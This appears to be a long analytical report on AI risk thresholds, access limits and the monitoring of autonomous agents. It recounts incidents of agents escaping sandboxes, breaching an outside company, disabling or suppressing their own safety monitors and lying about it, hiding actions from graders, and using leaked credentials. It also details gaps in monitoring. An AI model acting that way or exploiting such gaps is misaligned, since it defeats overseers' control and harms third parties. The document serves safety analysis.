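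The safety margin allows for differences between the test and real use. If the agent does not interfere with the monitor in any of 300 runs, the true rate of interference could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Models also improve between tests, so Google DeepMind (2025) applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level and uses early-warning evaluations to detect when a model is approaching one.

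The last step is to choose a response that breaks the path. The company might suspend unattended work if the agent stops the monitor in any run, and resume it only when the monitor has its own account. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends pairing each risk threshold with a measurable target for the safeguards. Developers would derive the target by estimating the probability of each step on the path. The company's target might be that the monitor keeps running in 999 of 1,000 attempts to stop it.

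### The case for capability thresholds

A developer can measure a model's abilities before giving it any access. If tests in March show that a model can get from an ordinary account to root, customers have time to strengthen their barriers before its release in May. A limit on access provides no such warning, because an agent's list of permissions is the same whether the model behind it is weak or strong.

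Capability thresholds also cover access that nobody granted. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were permitted to use only a disposable sandbox, one of the lowest levels of access. A permission threshold set at administrator rights would not have applied to them, and only an estimate of their abilities could have shown that the sandbox was too weak to contain them.

Anthropic (2026), reviewing two and a half years of its scaling policy, reports that such thresholds pushed it to build stronger safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, which it activated in May 2025. However, it found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful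 models were available by the time such studies finished.

Anthropic added the safeguards anyway, as a precaution, which is the sensible response to an unclear result. A capability threshold can therefore still be useful to the company that wrote it, even when it is unclear whether a model has crossed it. However, an unclear result is a poor argument for anyone else to act. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors, but its own doubts weakened the case.

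The wording of existing thresholds adds to the ambiguity. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes them as largely qualitative or based on capability. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) adds that many do not make clear whether they measure a model's raw ability or its ability in a particular setting. For example, a model that can "automate attacks" with an expert's help may be unable to do so with a novice's. The word "capability" can also cover access. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) counts running code and changing an agent's permissions as capabilities, though most administrators would call both access.

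### The case for permission thresholds

The fullest argument for limiting access is Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a report for policymakers by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues. They found no agreement on which abilities an AI system needs to cause a loss of control, which smaller skills make up those abilities, or how much of each is dangerous. They also found no accepted way to judge combinations of abilities, such as when a model is fairly good at both hacking and deception but below the threshold for each.

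They still think that a framework built on abilities would be ideal. Since policymakers need something they can use now, they propose limits on three things outside the model:

- The deployment context is the task together with the place where the system does it. A system that transcribes old documents for an army poses much less risk than one that helps to choose targets.
- Affordances are the resources the system can act through, such as an internet connection or the means to create cloud accounts.
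- Permissions are what it may do with those resources. An agent might be able to open a social media site and read posts but have no permission to publish any.

They would have the operator ask whether the task needs each affordance, think through every action it makes possible, and use permissions to rule out as many of the harmful ones as feasible. The operator should repeat this at set intervals and whenever the risk changes. They would reject a few deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

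Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 scenarios, and plotted them by severity and by how hard the harm would be to interrupt. Eight were cases of "bounded" loss of control, which people could contain, though perhaps with great difficulty. The other four were "strict", meaning permanent harm on the scale of human extinction. An agent that deletes a company's database counts only as a "deviation", and judging by the damage, the Hugging Face breach probably does too. But the same limits on access would help against both small and large accidents.

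The main advantage of such limits is that people can check them today. For the night-time agent, a rule might forbid any agent to run unattended under an account that can stop the agent's monitor. An auditor can check this by comparing the agent's user ID with the monitor's and seeing whether the agent's account has administrator rights, and the result does not depend on the model. The *Playbook* contains no rule this specific. Two careful administrators could apply its principle of granting "the minimum necessary" to the same agent and reach different answers. The principle becomes a threshold only when someone names the level of access that requires approval.

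Stix and colleagues expect their approach to face two problems in the longer term. Limits make an agent less useful, so the pressure to relax them will grow as agents improve. A more advanced system might also persuade people to grant it more access, or get around the limits in ways nobody foresees. Apollo Research describes each change in a system's abilities or access as another "roll of the dice". If a strong enough model can get past a limit, people relying on that limit need some idea of how strong their model is, which brings back the uncertainty about capabilities that the *Playbook* set out to avoid.

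### Deriving limits from wrong answers

An operator who accepts the *Playbook* still has to decide which permissions to remove first. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) proposes starting from a model's mistakes. The operator gives the model multiple-choice questions that resemble its future work and, for each wrong answer the model chooses, lists the permissions it would need to carry that answer out. The operator then removes the permissions that the right answer does not need.

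One example is an AI assistant at an American intelligence agency. Someone has uploaded 11 pages of handwritten notes from a top secret briefing, and only some of the lines have classification markings. An analyst cleared only for secret material asks for a summary. The assistant should propose markings for the unmarked lines, leave those lines out of the summary, and tell the analyst that a human has to review them. It would be wrong to mark all those lines top secret, mark them all unclassified, or summarise them without marking them. The last two could give top secret information to the analyst.

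Pistillo and colleagues list ten permissions that the wrong answers would plausibly require. Two of them are unnecessary for the right answer: writing the proposed markings into the notes and drawing on unmarked lines for a summary. Without those two, the assistant can still do its job, but it can't follow any of the three wrong answers.

The method is a tidy way to apply least privilege, and an agency can use it without waiting for agreement on dangerous capabilities. So far it is only a proposal, because the question is an invented example and the paper reports no answers from models. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge the usual faults of benchmarks, including poor realism, gaps in coverage, and models that recognise when they are being tested.

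They also assume effective enforcement, which is difficult in this example. A file permission covers a whole document, not single lines, and the assistant has to read the unmarked lines to propose markings for them. The permission would therefore be "removed" only by an instruction in the prompt unless the agency used two separate steps, one to propose markings from the full document and another to write the summary from a copy without the unmarked lines.

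Removing permissions also fails when the agent needs the same permission for right and wrong actions. The night-time agent may have to stop programs that hang, so the operator can't remove the permission that also lets it stop a monitor running under the agent's own account. Running the monitor under a separate account solves the problem, but it takes someone who understands operating systems to see this, and a benchmark score wouldn't reveal it.

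### The sceptics' case

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI calls for extraordinary limits. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing, but they distinguish capability from power and would concentrate on keeping capable systems from gaining power. They say people who fear superintelligence assume that a capable enough system will gain power, and so concentrate on making it share human interests.

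"AI as Normal Technology" proposes controlling AI systems mostly with tools that other fields already use, such as least privilege, access controls, circuit breakers that halt a system when it passes a preset limit, and designs that make actions reversible. It rejects human approval of every action, because the person would end up approving actions without scrutiny or the product would lose to a less safe competitor. It predicts that market forces will be the main reason companies control their AI, since "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense".

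Others object to any fixed line. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found researchers divided over red lines for AI systems that do AI research. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it stands for. Another worried that lines set early would hold back useful work. A former researcher at a leading laboratory called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

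That last remark mostly answers the charge of arbitrariness. Somebody has to know before the night shift begins whether the agent may run, and a crude rule that an outsider can check is safer than a fine judgement by the person who wants the work done. This holds even though a limit of 900 unattended actions would do about as well as 1,000. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed how much room developers have when the wording leaves the judgement to them. The worry about decoupling applies mainly to abstract abilities such as "autonomous self-improvement". It applies less to an agent's ability to stop its own monitor, which is concrete and is itself part of the danger.

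The claim that ordinary least privilege is enough is harder to answer, because a permission threshold is mostly least privilege plus a rule about who approves exceptions. One reply is that agents do not yet commonly run under least privilege. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems and examined five commercial agents. Deterministic enforcement, where fixed code applies the rule every time, was common in the research but nearly absent from the products. The products were better at letting users change or revoke permissions they had already given.

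Least privilege also normally applies to one agent at a time. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that two agents can each stay within their permissions and together still break a company's rules, as with the code reviewer and the release agent in Zou and colleagues' example. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would handle part of this by letting an agent pass on only the access that the delegated task needs. But in the coding agents that Li and colleagues tested, sub-agents could write wherever their parent agents could.

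The appeal to market forces is the weakest part of the sceptics' case. Market forces work best when the company that runs an agent also bears the consequences of its mistakes, but Hugging Face was not testing OpenAI's agents and had no say in how OpenAI confined them.

### The same agent, more actions

Least privilege limits what each action may do, but it does not limit how many actions an agent takes. An invented example shows why the number matters. Suppose each action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of including a harmful step that no safeguard catches, and that actions are independent of one another. The chance of at least one such step in n actions is

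1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^n

The last column of the table shows the same calculation if tighter permissions make nine in ten of the harmful steps impossible.

| Actions | What might take that many | Chance of harm | With tighter permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | One supervised session | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| 20,000 | One agent that runs unattended for a month | 18% | 2% |
| 100,000 | Five such agents | 63% | 10% |

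The model is equally capable in every row, so a capability test would give the same result for each. Yet the chance of harm rises more than a thousandfold from the first row to the last, only because the agent kept running and the company started more copies. Five agents with tighter permissions are less risky than one agent with the original permissions.

A company can also use the formula to limit how many actions a system may take. If the rate of harmful steps is 1 in 100,000 actions and the company would accept a 1% chance of harm, it could allow about 1,000 actions. But the rate is hard to establish. To show with 95% confidence that it is no higher than 1 in 100,000, the company would have to watch about 300,000 realistic test actions without seeing one harmful step.

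The assumption of independence is almost certainly false. Copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so their mistakes will tend to cluster, which makes a month without any harm more likely but a bad month much worse. The Hugging Face agents also passed their discoveries to one another. An agent that stops its monitor also makes every later harmful step more likely to go undetected. The percentages illustrate how exposure adds up and are not an estimate for any real agent.

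### Where the sides part

Few people defend one kind of threshold alone. Stix and colleagues call their approach complementary to work on capabilities, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre proposes a "dual-trigger" framework that adds safety benchmarks to capability triggers. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that neither ability nor legitimate access is enough reason to let an agent act, and that an agent's authority should be reversible and last only as long as current evidence supports it. The remaining disputes are over whether permissions hold against strong models, whether tests can show that a model is unable to do something, and who should pay for restricted access.

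If permissions always held, an operator would hardly need to know what a model can do. Schneier argues in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that nobody can list every restriction an AI system needs, because a creative system will find the ones people forgot. Allowing only listed actions avoids part of this problem, since anything nobody thought of is blocked by default, but the enforcement can still fail. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI's network controls stopped an agent that already had root on its virtual machine, but Claude Mythos Preview escaped every type of flawed container in SandboxEscapeBench.

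A permission is only as strong as the barrier that enforces it, and a barrier that contains one model may not contain a more capable one. A permission threshold can therefore specify what an agent may reach and for how long, while a capability threshold can specify when the existing barrier is no longer good enough. For example, a model able to escape common containers would have to run in a virtual machine or on separate hardware. People who believe that barriers will keep up with models will rely mostly on permissions. If they doubt it, they will want a capability level at which the work stops.

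**Can tests show inability?** Google DeepMind tried to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. It argued that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and awareness of its own situation to do this, and that tests showed Gemini lacked at least one. Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months examining this argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises the argument's clarity but finds the claim about stealth unproven.

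The reviewers looked for cases of severe harm that required no stealth and found two accidents. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both accidents depended on access to a privileged system and the failure of ordinary checks. DeepMind may have been concerned only with scheming models, and the reviewers could not tell from its paper whether mistakes were in scope. The examples still show that a model incapable of scheming can be dangerous if it has the wrong access.

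*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) builds on DeepMind's safety case to develop one that relies mainly on control measures, and finds strong grounds for dropping the inability argument altogether. Both halves of that argument rest on the same kind of proxy test. A model might recognise the test and behave differently, and tools, memory or accumulated context might make the deployed system stealthier than the tested model. Inability remains a good argument for a weak model or for a single very hard step on a path. But an operator would be unwise to grant broad access to a model that already escapes containers just because it failed such a test.

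The burden of a capability threshold falls first on the developer, as OpenAI's delayed training runs showed, and then on every customer who has to wait for the model. A permission threshold burdens each company or person who runs an agent, because they get less work out of it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor object that precautionary restrictions burden people who are not directly responsible for the harm. They also want supporters to say where the restrictions would end, arguing that the demands will otherwise grow with each new model.

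The essay is mainly about people who misuse AI, and the objection is strongest there because a ban on releasing a model punishes many users for the acts of a few. The objection is weaker when a company gives its own agent administrator rights, because the restricted company also creates the risk. The essay's demand for a stated limit is fair in both cases, and a permission threshold can meet it more easily than a threshold based on an ability that nobody can measure precisely.

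Competition also affects how burdensome a restriction is. Anthropic warns that safeguards for its higher capability levels may be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and cites a RAND report that calls the strictest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible". Many limits on access are much easier to adopt. A company can move its monitor to a separate account immediately, without waiting for its competitors. Switching its agents off every night is harder to do alone, because a competitor that leaves its own agents running will finish sooner.

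## How are thresholds monitored?

A threshold works only if somebody notices when an AI system crosses it. An operator has to watch the model's ability, the agent's access and the agent's conduct, which change at different speeds. Ability changes when a developer trains a new model or gives an old one more computing power. Access changes whenever somebody adds a permission, and conduct can change from one command to the next.

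### Testing what a model can do

Developers run most capability tests themselves, before release and increasingly during training. Outside evaluators also run tests. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that some evaluations measure ability, some look for bad behaviour, and others examine a company's safety procedures.

A test gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, because a model that fails may succeed with more tokens or tries. OpenAI moved Astra from a possible Critical rating to a confirmed one only after further testing. Repeating the tests makes sense after any new training, new tools or larger token budget.

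Some behaviour takes longer to appear than a test lasts. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before letting staff use the model widely as an agent. The most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use, because a day was too short to test long tasks on a network. Verma and Tkeshelashvili would keep such tests but rely more on staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

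Models can also recognise when they are being tested. In about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behaviour tests, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. The share was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with high autonomy, which matter most for control of a machine. Good behaviour in a test that the model recognises is weak evidence of how it will behave in a real task that it does not take for a test, although recognition does not prove that it behaved differently. Evaluators cannot simply correct the score, because nobody knows how the model would have behaved if it had not suspected a test.

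Test results also depend on where the test starts. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview did not begin sabotage by itself, but when evaluators placed it partway through an act of sabotage, it continued twice as often as earlier models and usually tried to hide what it was doing.

Tests can also exaggerate the danger. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 report in which UK AISI criticised tests of scheming for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions and inviting overstated conclusions. Researchers who defend the tests reply that the results show what a model can do in particular circumstances, even if not what it will do in ordinary use. That defence is fair, but it means an operator still needs to watch the agent at work.

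### Keeping an inventory of access

An access inventory lists each agent's account and group memberships, its credentials, its scheduled jobs, and the folders and network addresses it may use. A good one also records who approved each item and when it expires. For the agent that cleans up a company's servers at night, an administrator could generate the list every morning and compare it with the approved version. Any difference is either a change somebody forgot to record or access the agent gained without approval.

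Access tends to grow through small approvals. An engineer might lend the agent a key for one migration and never take it back, then add the agent to a group so that it can read one log. Neither step would seem to cross a threshold, but after a year of such approvals the agent might be able to reach all of the company's systems. Expiry dates help because they end access that people forget to revoke.

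Agents also start programs that have their own access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports several cases in which an agent at OpenAI launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off. OpenAI still monitored the agent, but not the new deployment. The company plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of every category of workload, and to automatically terminate workloads that fall short.

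An operator can't inventory passwords it doesn't know about. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI pauses AI model training second time in 3 months*, some of OpenAI's agents found other people's login details exposed online and used them. OpenAI needed a record of what its agents did to notice this.

### Which events reveal a change of level

Programs must ask the kernel to start a process, open a file or make a connection, so the operating system is a natural place to record an agent's conduct. Several kinds of event can show that an agent has moved up the ladder:

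| Event | What it may reveal | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A new process that outlives the session | Unattended running | A test server that nobody closed |
| A process that changes account, or an account that joins a privileged group | Administrator rights | An approved installation |
| A new scheduled job, service or start-up entry | Persistence | An update checker |
| A write outside the allowed folders | Access to the rest of the account, or changed settings | A package manager's temporary files |
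| A connection to a new network address | Access to other machines, or data leaving | A new software library |
| New code in the kernel | Kernel access | A driver update |

A coding agent may start hundreds of processes in an hour, so an alarm for every new one would be useless. The operator has to decide which events the agent's job never requires. The night-time agent, for example, has to stop processes but has no reason to create a scheduled job or switch accounts, so either event could justify an immediate pause.

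*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) explains why a list of events is often not enough. A log inside the harness might record that the agent ran a script, and the kernel's log might record that a shell wrote to a file. Neither shows whether the write was part of the work the user requested or the result of a prompt injection.

AgentSight records both the text passing between the agent and the model and the processes, files and connections that follow. It does this with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel. It links a reply from the model to an action if the process behind the action descends from the agent, if the action comes within a fraction of a second of the reply, or if a file name or address in the reply appears again in the action. A second model then checks the linked record for anything that does not fit the task.

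In one staged attack, a coding agent was building a program when a hidden prompt made it send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model concluded that the agent's actions did not match its goal. The tool slowed three programming tasks by an average of 2.9%. The test shows that the method can detect an attack, but a single test is too few to estimate how often it would miss one.

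AgentSight follows only the agent and the processes descended from it, so it loses track of scheduled jobs, which the system's scheduler starts, perhaps hours after the agent has exited. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that solves this by labelling each request to the model. The label passes to the process that acts on the request, to any file that process writes, and to any process that later opens or runs the file. When the scheduler runs the job, the label links the job to the original request.

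The tool traced a delayed job this way. It also traced a command in one session to an instruction that an earlier session had left in a project file. It slowed three tasks by 4.5% to 8%. However, labels can spread until they connect almost everything, and Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often a label is wrong or missing.

Zheng and colleagues call the boundaries they observe "tamper-proof". That is reasonable for an agent with an ordinary account, which cannot remove programs that an administrator loaded into the kernel. An agent with root might be able to, so these tools are less reliable at the level of access where an operator needs them most.

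### Keeping the log and the monitor out of reach

Because an agent can falsify any log it can write to, an operator should send each event to another machine as it happens, using an account that can add entries but not change or delete them. This preserves the entries from the minutes before a takeover. The other machine can also raise an alarm if entries stop arriving.

The monitor's settings need the same protection. SecurityBrief New Zealand, describing an earlier OpenAI monitor, had already noted that internal coding agents can inspect the code behind safeguards and in some cases try to alter it. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reports that two of them did so, on 3 and 6 October 2026.

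In the first case, a researcher asked an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol to collect feedback from Slack without posting anything there. The agent applied the rule to safety alerts too and suppressed them, so the monitor kept recording problems but sent no alerts. In the second, an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed the monitor while moving a program to new code, and denied having removed it when the user asked. Help Net Security reports that both agents were doing ordinary engineering work. OpenAI did not give either case its highest severity rating, and nothing stopped the runs automatically.

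OpenAI uses a model to review its coding agents' actions, and it responded by instructing that model to block attempts to disable monitoring. OpenAI says it does not yet have a satisfying explanation for the behaviour. The reviewer should help, but removing unneeded permissions is a firmer remedy. An agent that collects feedback does not need write access to the list of people who receive alerts. Engineers who maintain the monitor with an agent's help do need that access, and another person could approve their changes.

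A harmful act that the system allowed can look routine even in a perfect log. OpenAI found at least 53 cases in which an agent had uploaded an image from a ChatGPT user's activity to an image-hosting site. At the kernel level, each upload was an ordinary network request. Bao and colleagues argue that whether a write to the file that schedules jobs is benign or malicious depends on the request that prompted it.

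A model that reads the agent's conversation can make that comparison but can misread what happened. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI's monitoring sometimes treated an agent's failure to find information as a sign that the agent had stayed inside its sandbox, even though its requests had reached outside services. A network log would have been better evidence in those cases.

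### OpenAI's system of August 2026

Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement-learning runs. OpenAI acknowledged in October that the cyber evaluations in which the breach began had no active monitor for misaligned behaviour. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explains in The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had underestimated the model. OpenAI had in effect decided whether to monitor the model's behaviour based on an estimate of its ability, so when that estimate was too low, nobody was looking for the behaviour that would have revealed the error.

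The system that OpenAI described on 18 August works in stages:

1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators.
2. The investigators, which use progressively more computing power, examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destruction and attempts to defeat safeguards.
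3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system first surfaces the activity. A likely breach of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. If those teams cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The August rules cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and any use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, though this varies widely between workloads. The estimate covers only the monitored work, not OpenAI's whole computing supply, although The Next Web calls it "a fifth of the machine".

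NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that by late October, OpenAI had begun sending activity from frontier reinforcement-learning runs and internal use of Codex straight to a reviewing model, skipping the small detectors. For other work, OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the detectors passed, in case they missed something. In sensitive work, a final stage compares the agent's transcript with network logs and other records. This comparison is especially valuable because it does not depend on what the agent wrote about itself. By 18 November, OpenAI said its monitoring covered every internal deployment that uses tools.

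### What an agent can do in an hour

An agent that acts every ten seconds takes six actions a minute, or 360 in an hour. The number of actions before a response is

actions = number of agents × delay in seconds / seconds per action

The same terms apply to OpenAI's targets and to its response to an incident on 20 September, when a model in training got past network isolation. The ten-second interval is an illustration, not the speed of OpenAI's agents.

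| Point reached | Delay | Actions by one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Target for an alert | 30 minutes | 180 |
| Pause if staff cannot dismiss the alert | 60 minutes | 360 |
| 20 September: alert | About 15 minutes | 90 |
| 20 September: a person starts the review | About 18 minutes | 108 |
| 20 September: the run stops | About 2.5 hours | 900 |

In September OpenAI beat its target for the alert, but the run continued long after a person had begun to look at it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. OpenAI then revised its procedures for stopping a run. Faster detection would have saved at most 15 minutes, so a reliable way to stop the run was more important.

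The hour allowed by OpenAI's targets also excludes the time before the system detects anything. OpenAI is working towards checks at most 30 minutes apart for frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex use. If the wait for a check, the alert and the decision each took the full 30 minutes, one agent could take 540 actions in the 90 minutes before the pause. With 700 agents, the number that joined the attack on Hugging Face, the total would be 378,000.

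OpenAI replayed the July breach with its new monitors. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face's systems. That would have been early enough to prevent the breach if somebody had stopped the run promptly. But OpenAI ran the reconstruction itself and knew what kind of incident it was looking for.

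A half-hour target suits an attack that takes days, but it would not have helped PocketOS, which lost its database in nine seconds. Only a check before the action can prevent that kind of harm. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes a monitor that blocks dangerous actions by coding agents as they happen. Apollo Research, which sells Watcher, claims that it catches 93% of severe failures, wrongly flags less than 1% of harmless actions and adds 3% to 5% to the agent's cost. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would interrupt the agent in the example three or four times an hour.

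OpenAI has taken a similar approach with the public version of Astra, using a monitor that can automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised. In ChatGPT and Codex, the monitor may ask the user to review the action. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks. An operator could reserve such checks for irreversible actions and review the rest afterwards.

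### What other developers watch

Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described how they monitor agents inside their own companies. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) finds that all three rely on layers of checks and on reading the model's reasoning, though they consider that reasoning fragile evidence. According to Verma and Tkeshelashvili, Mythos Preview considered how to hide its actions from the grader in one training episode but wrote none of this in its visible reasoning, so a monitor that read only that text would have missed it.

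As of mid-July, Anthropic mainly reviewed transcripts of internal use after the event, with monitoring models weaker than the ones they watched. It said that most high-risk internal use took place where its monitors operated but published no percentage. It checked some traffic only by sampling, at a rate of 0.2%, and the breaches during its cyber evaluations fell into that group. If each of the six runs involved had an independent 0.2% chance of selection, the chance of reviewing even one of them was

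1 − 0.998⁶ ≈ 1.2%

Sampling at that rate can estimate how common a frequent problem is, but it will almost always miss a rare one.

Outside reviewers have found gaps in monitoring at both OpenAI and Anthropic. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's earlier system in July and August and found that about 10% of the Codex traffic the system should have monitored between May and July may have escaped review. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the flaws. At Anthropic, a METR researcher spent three weeks testing part of the monitoring and found that very basic attempts at manipulation fooled the monitors. In October METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and judged the risk low. It based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than the safeguards, so the reassurance will weaken as the models improve.

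People also have to be available to respond. Diario TI reports that outside frontier training, OpenAI's system alerts people only during working hours, and that the company has switched off such alerts for internal Codex traffic. An alert at six on a Friday evening could therefore wait 63 hours, until nine on Monday morning, and an agent taking one action every ten seconds would take 22,680 actions in that time.

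### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders cannot find most of these gaps from published reports. An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with much of an employee's access. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had received desks, company laptops and access to internal tools. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company compared the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but admitted that the parallel is imperfect.

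METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only information in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks a removal is excessive. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers of evaluator. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information than METR but can also publish without approval. Those in the bottom tier need Anthropic's permission to publish.

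OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, and whether the safeguards would detect it. OpenAI may redact confidential information, but it may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but argues that access based on each project's needs falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised. That criticism seems right on the published terms.

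Financial ties can also weaken an evaluator's independence. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture for evaluation work and runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. All these arrangements are voluntary, unlike bank examinations, which banks cannot decline.

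### Incident reports and warning levels

Because legal duties to report incidents are narrow, much of what the public knows comes from developers' own disclosures. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on medicine spending gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal, including some private files but no individual's personal data. OpenAI discovered the access 54 days later, on 11 August, and told the Australian government on 10 September, after another 30 days. Shortening the first delay would have required better monitoring, since a reporting deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened only the second.

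Single reports are also hard to combine into a picture of how the danger is changing. Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, released in February 2026, borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. It lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation (competently pursuing the wrong goal), and drift in a model's behaviour over time. Gaining elevated permissions counts as unauthorised acquisition of resources. The observed cases then determine one of five warning levels, above a baseline of zero:

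| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators anywhere |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents in real use; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
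| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, and harm at scale |

The levels help describe a trend, but they combine where something happened with how serious it was. The Hugging Face breach began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but it caused measurable harm to an outside company, which suggests level 4. OpenAI's two October cases were isolated and happened during ordinary work, which suggests level 2, but the Astra agent also gave a false answer about the monitor. Two analysts could therefore assign different levels to the same evidence. They would agree more often if they recorded the setting, the harm and any concealment separately, and an operator could then set a response for each.
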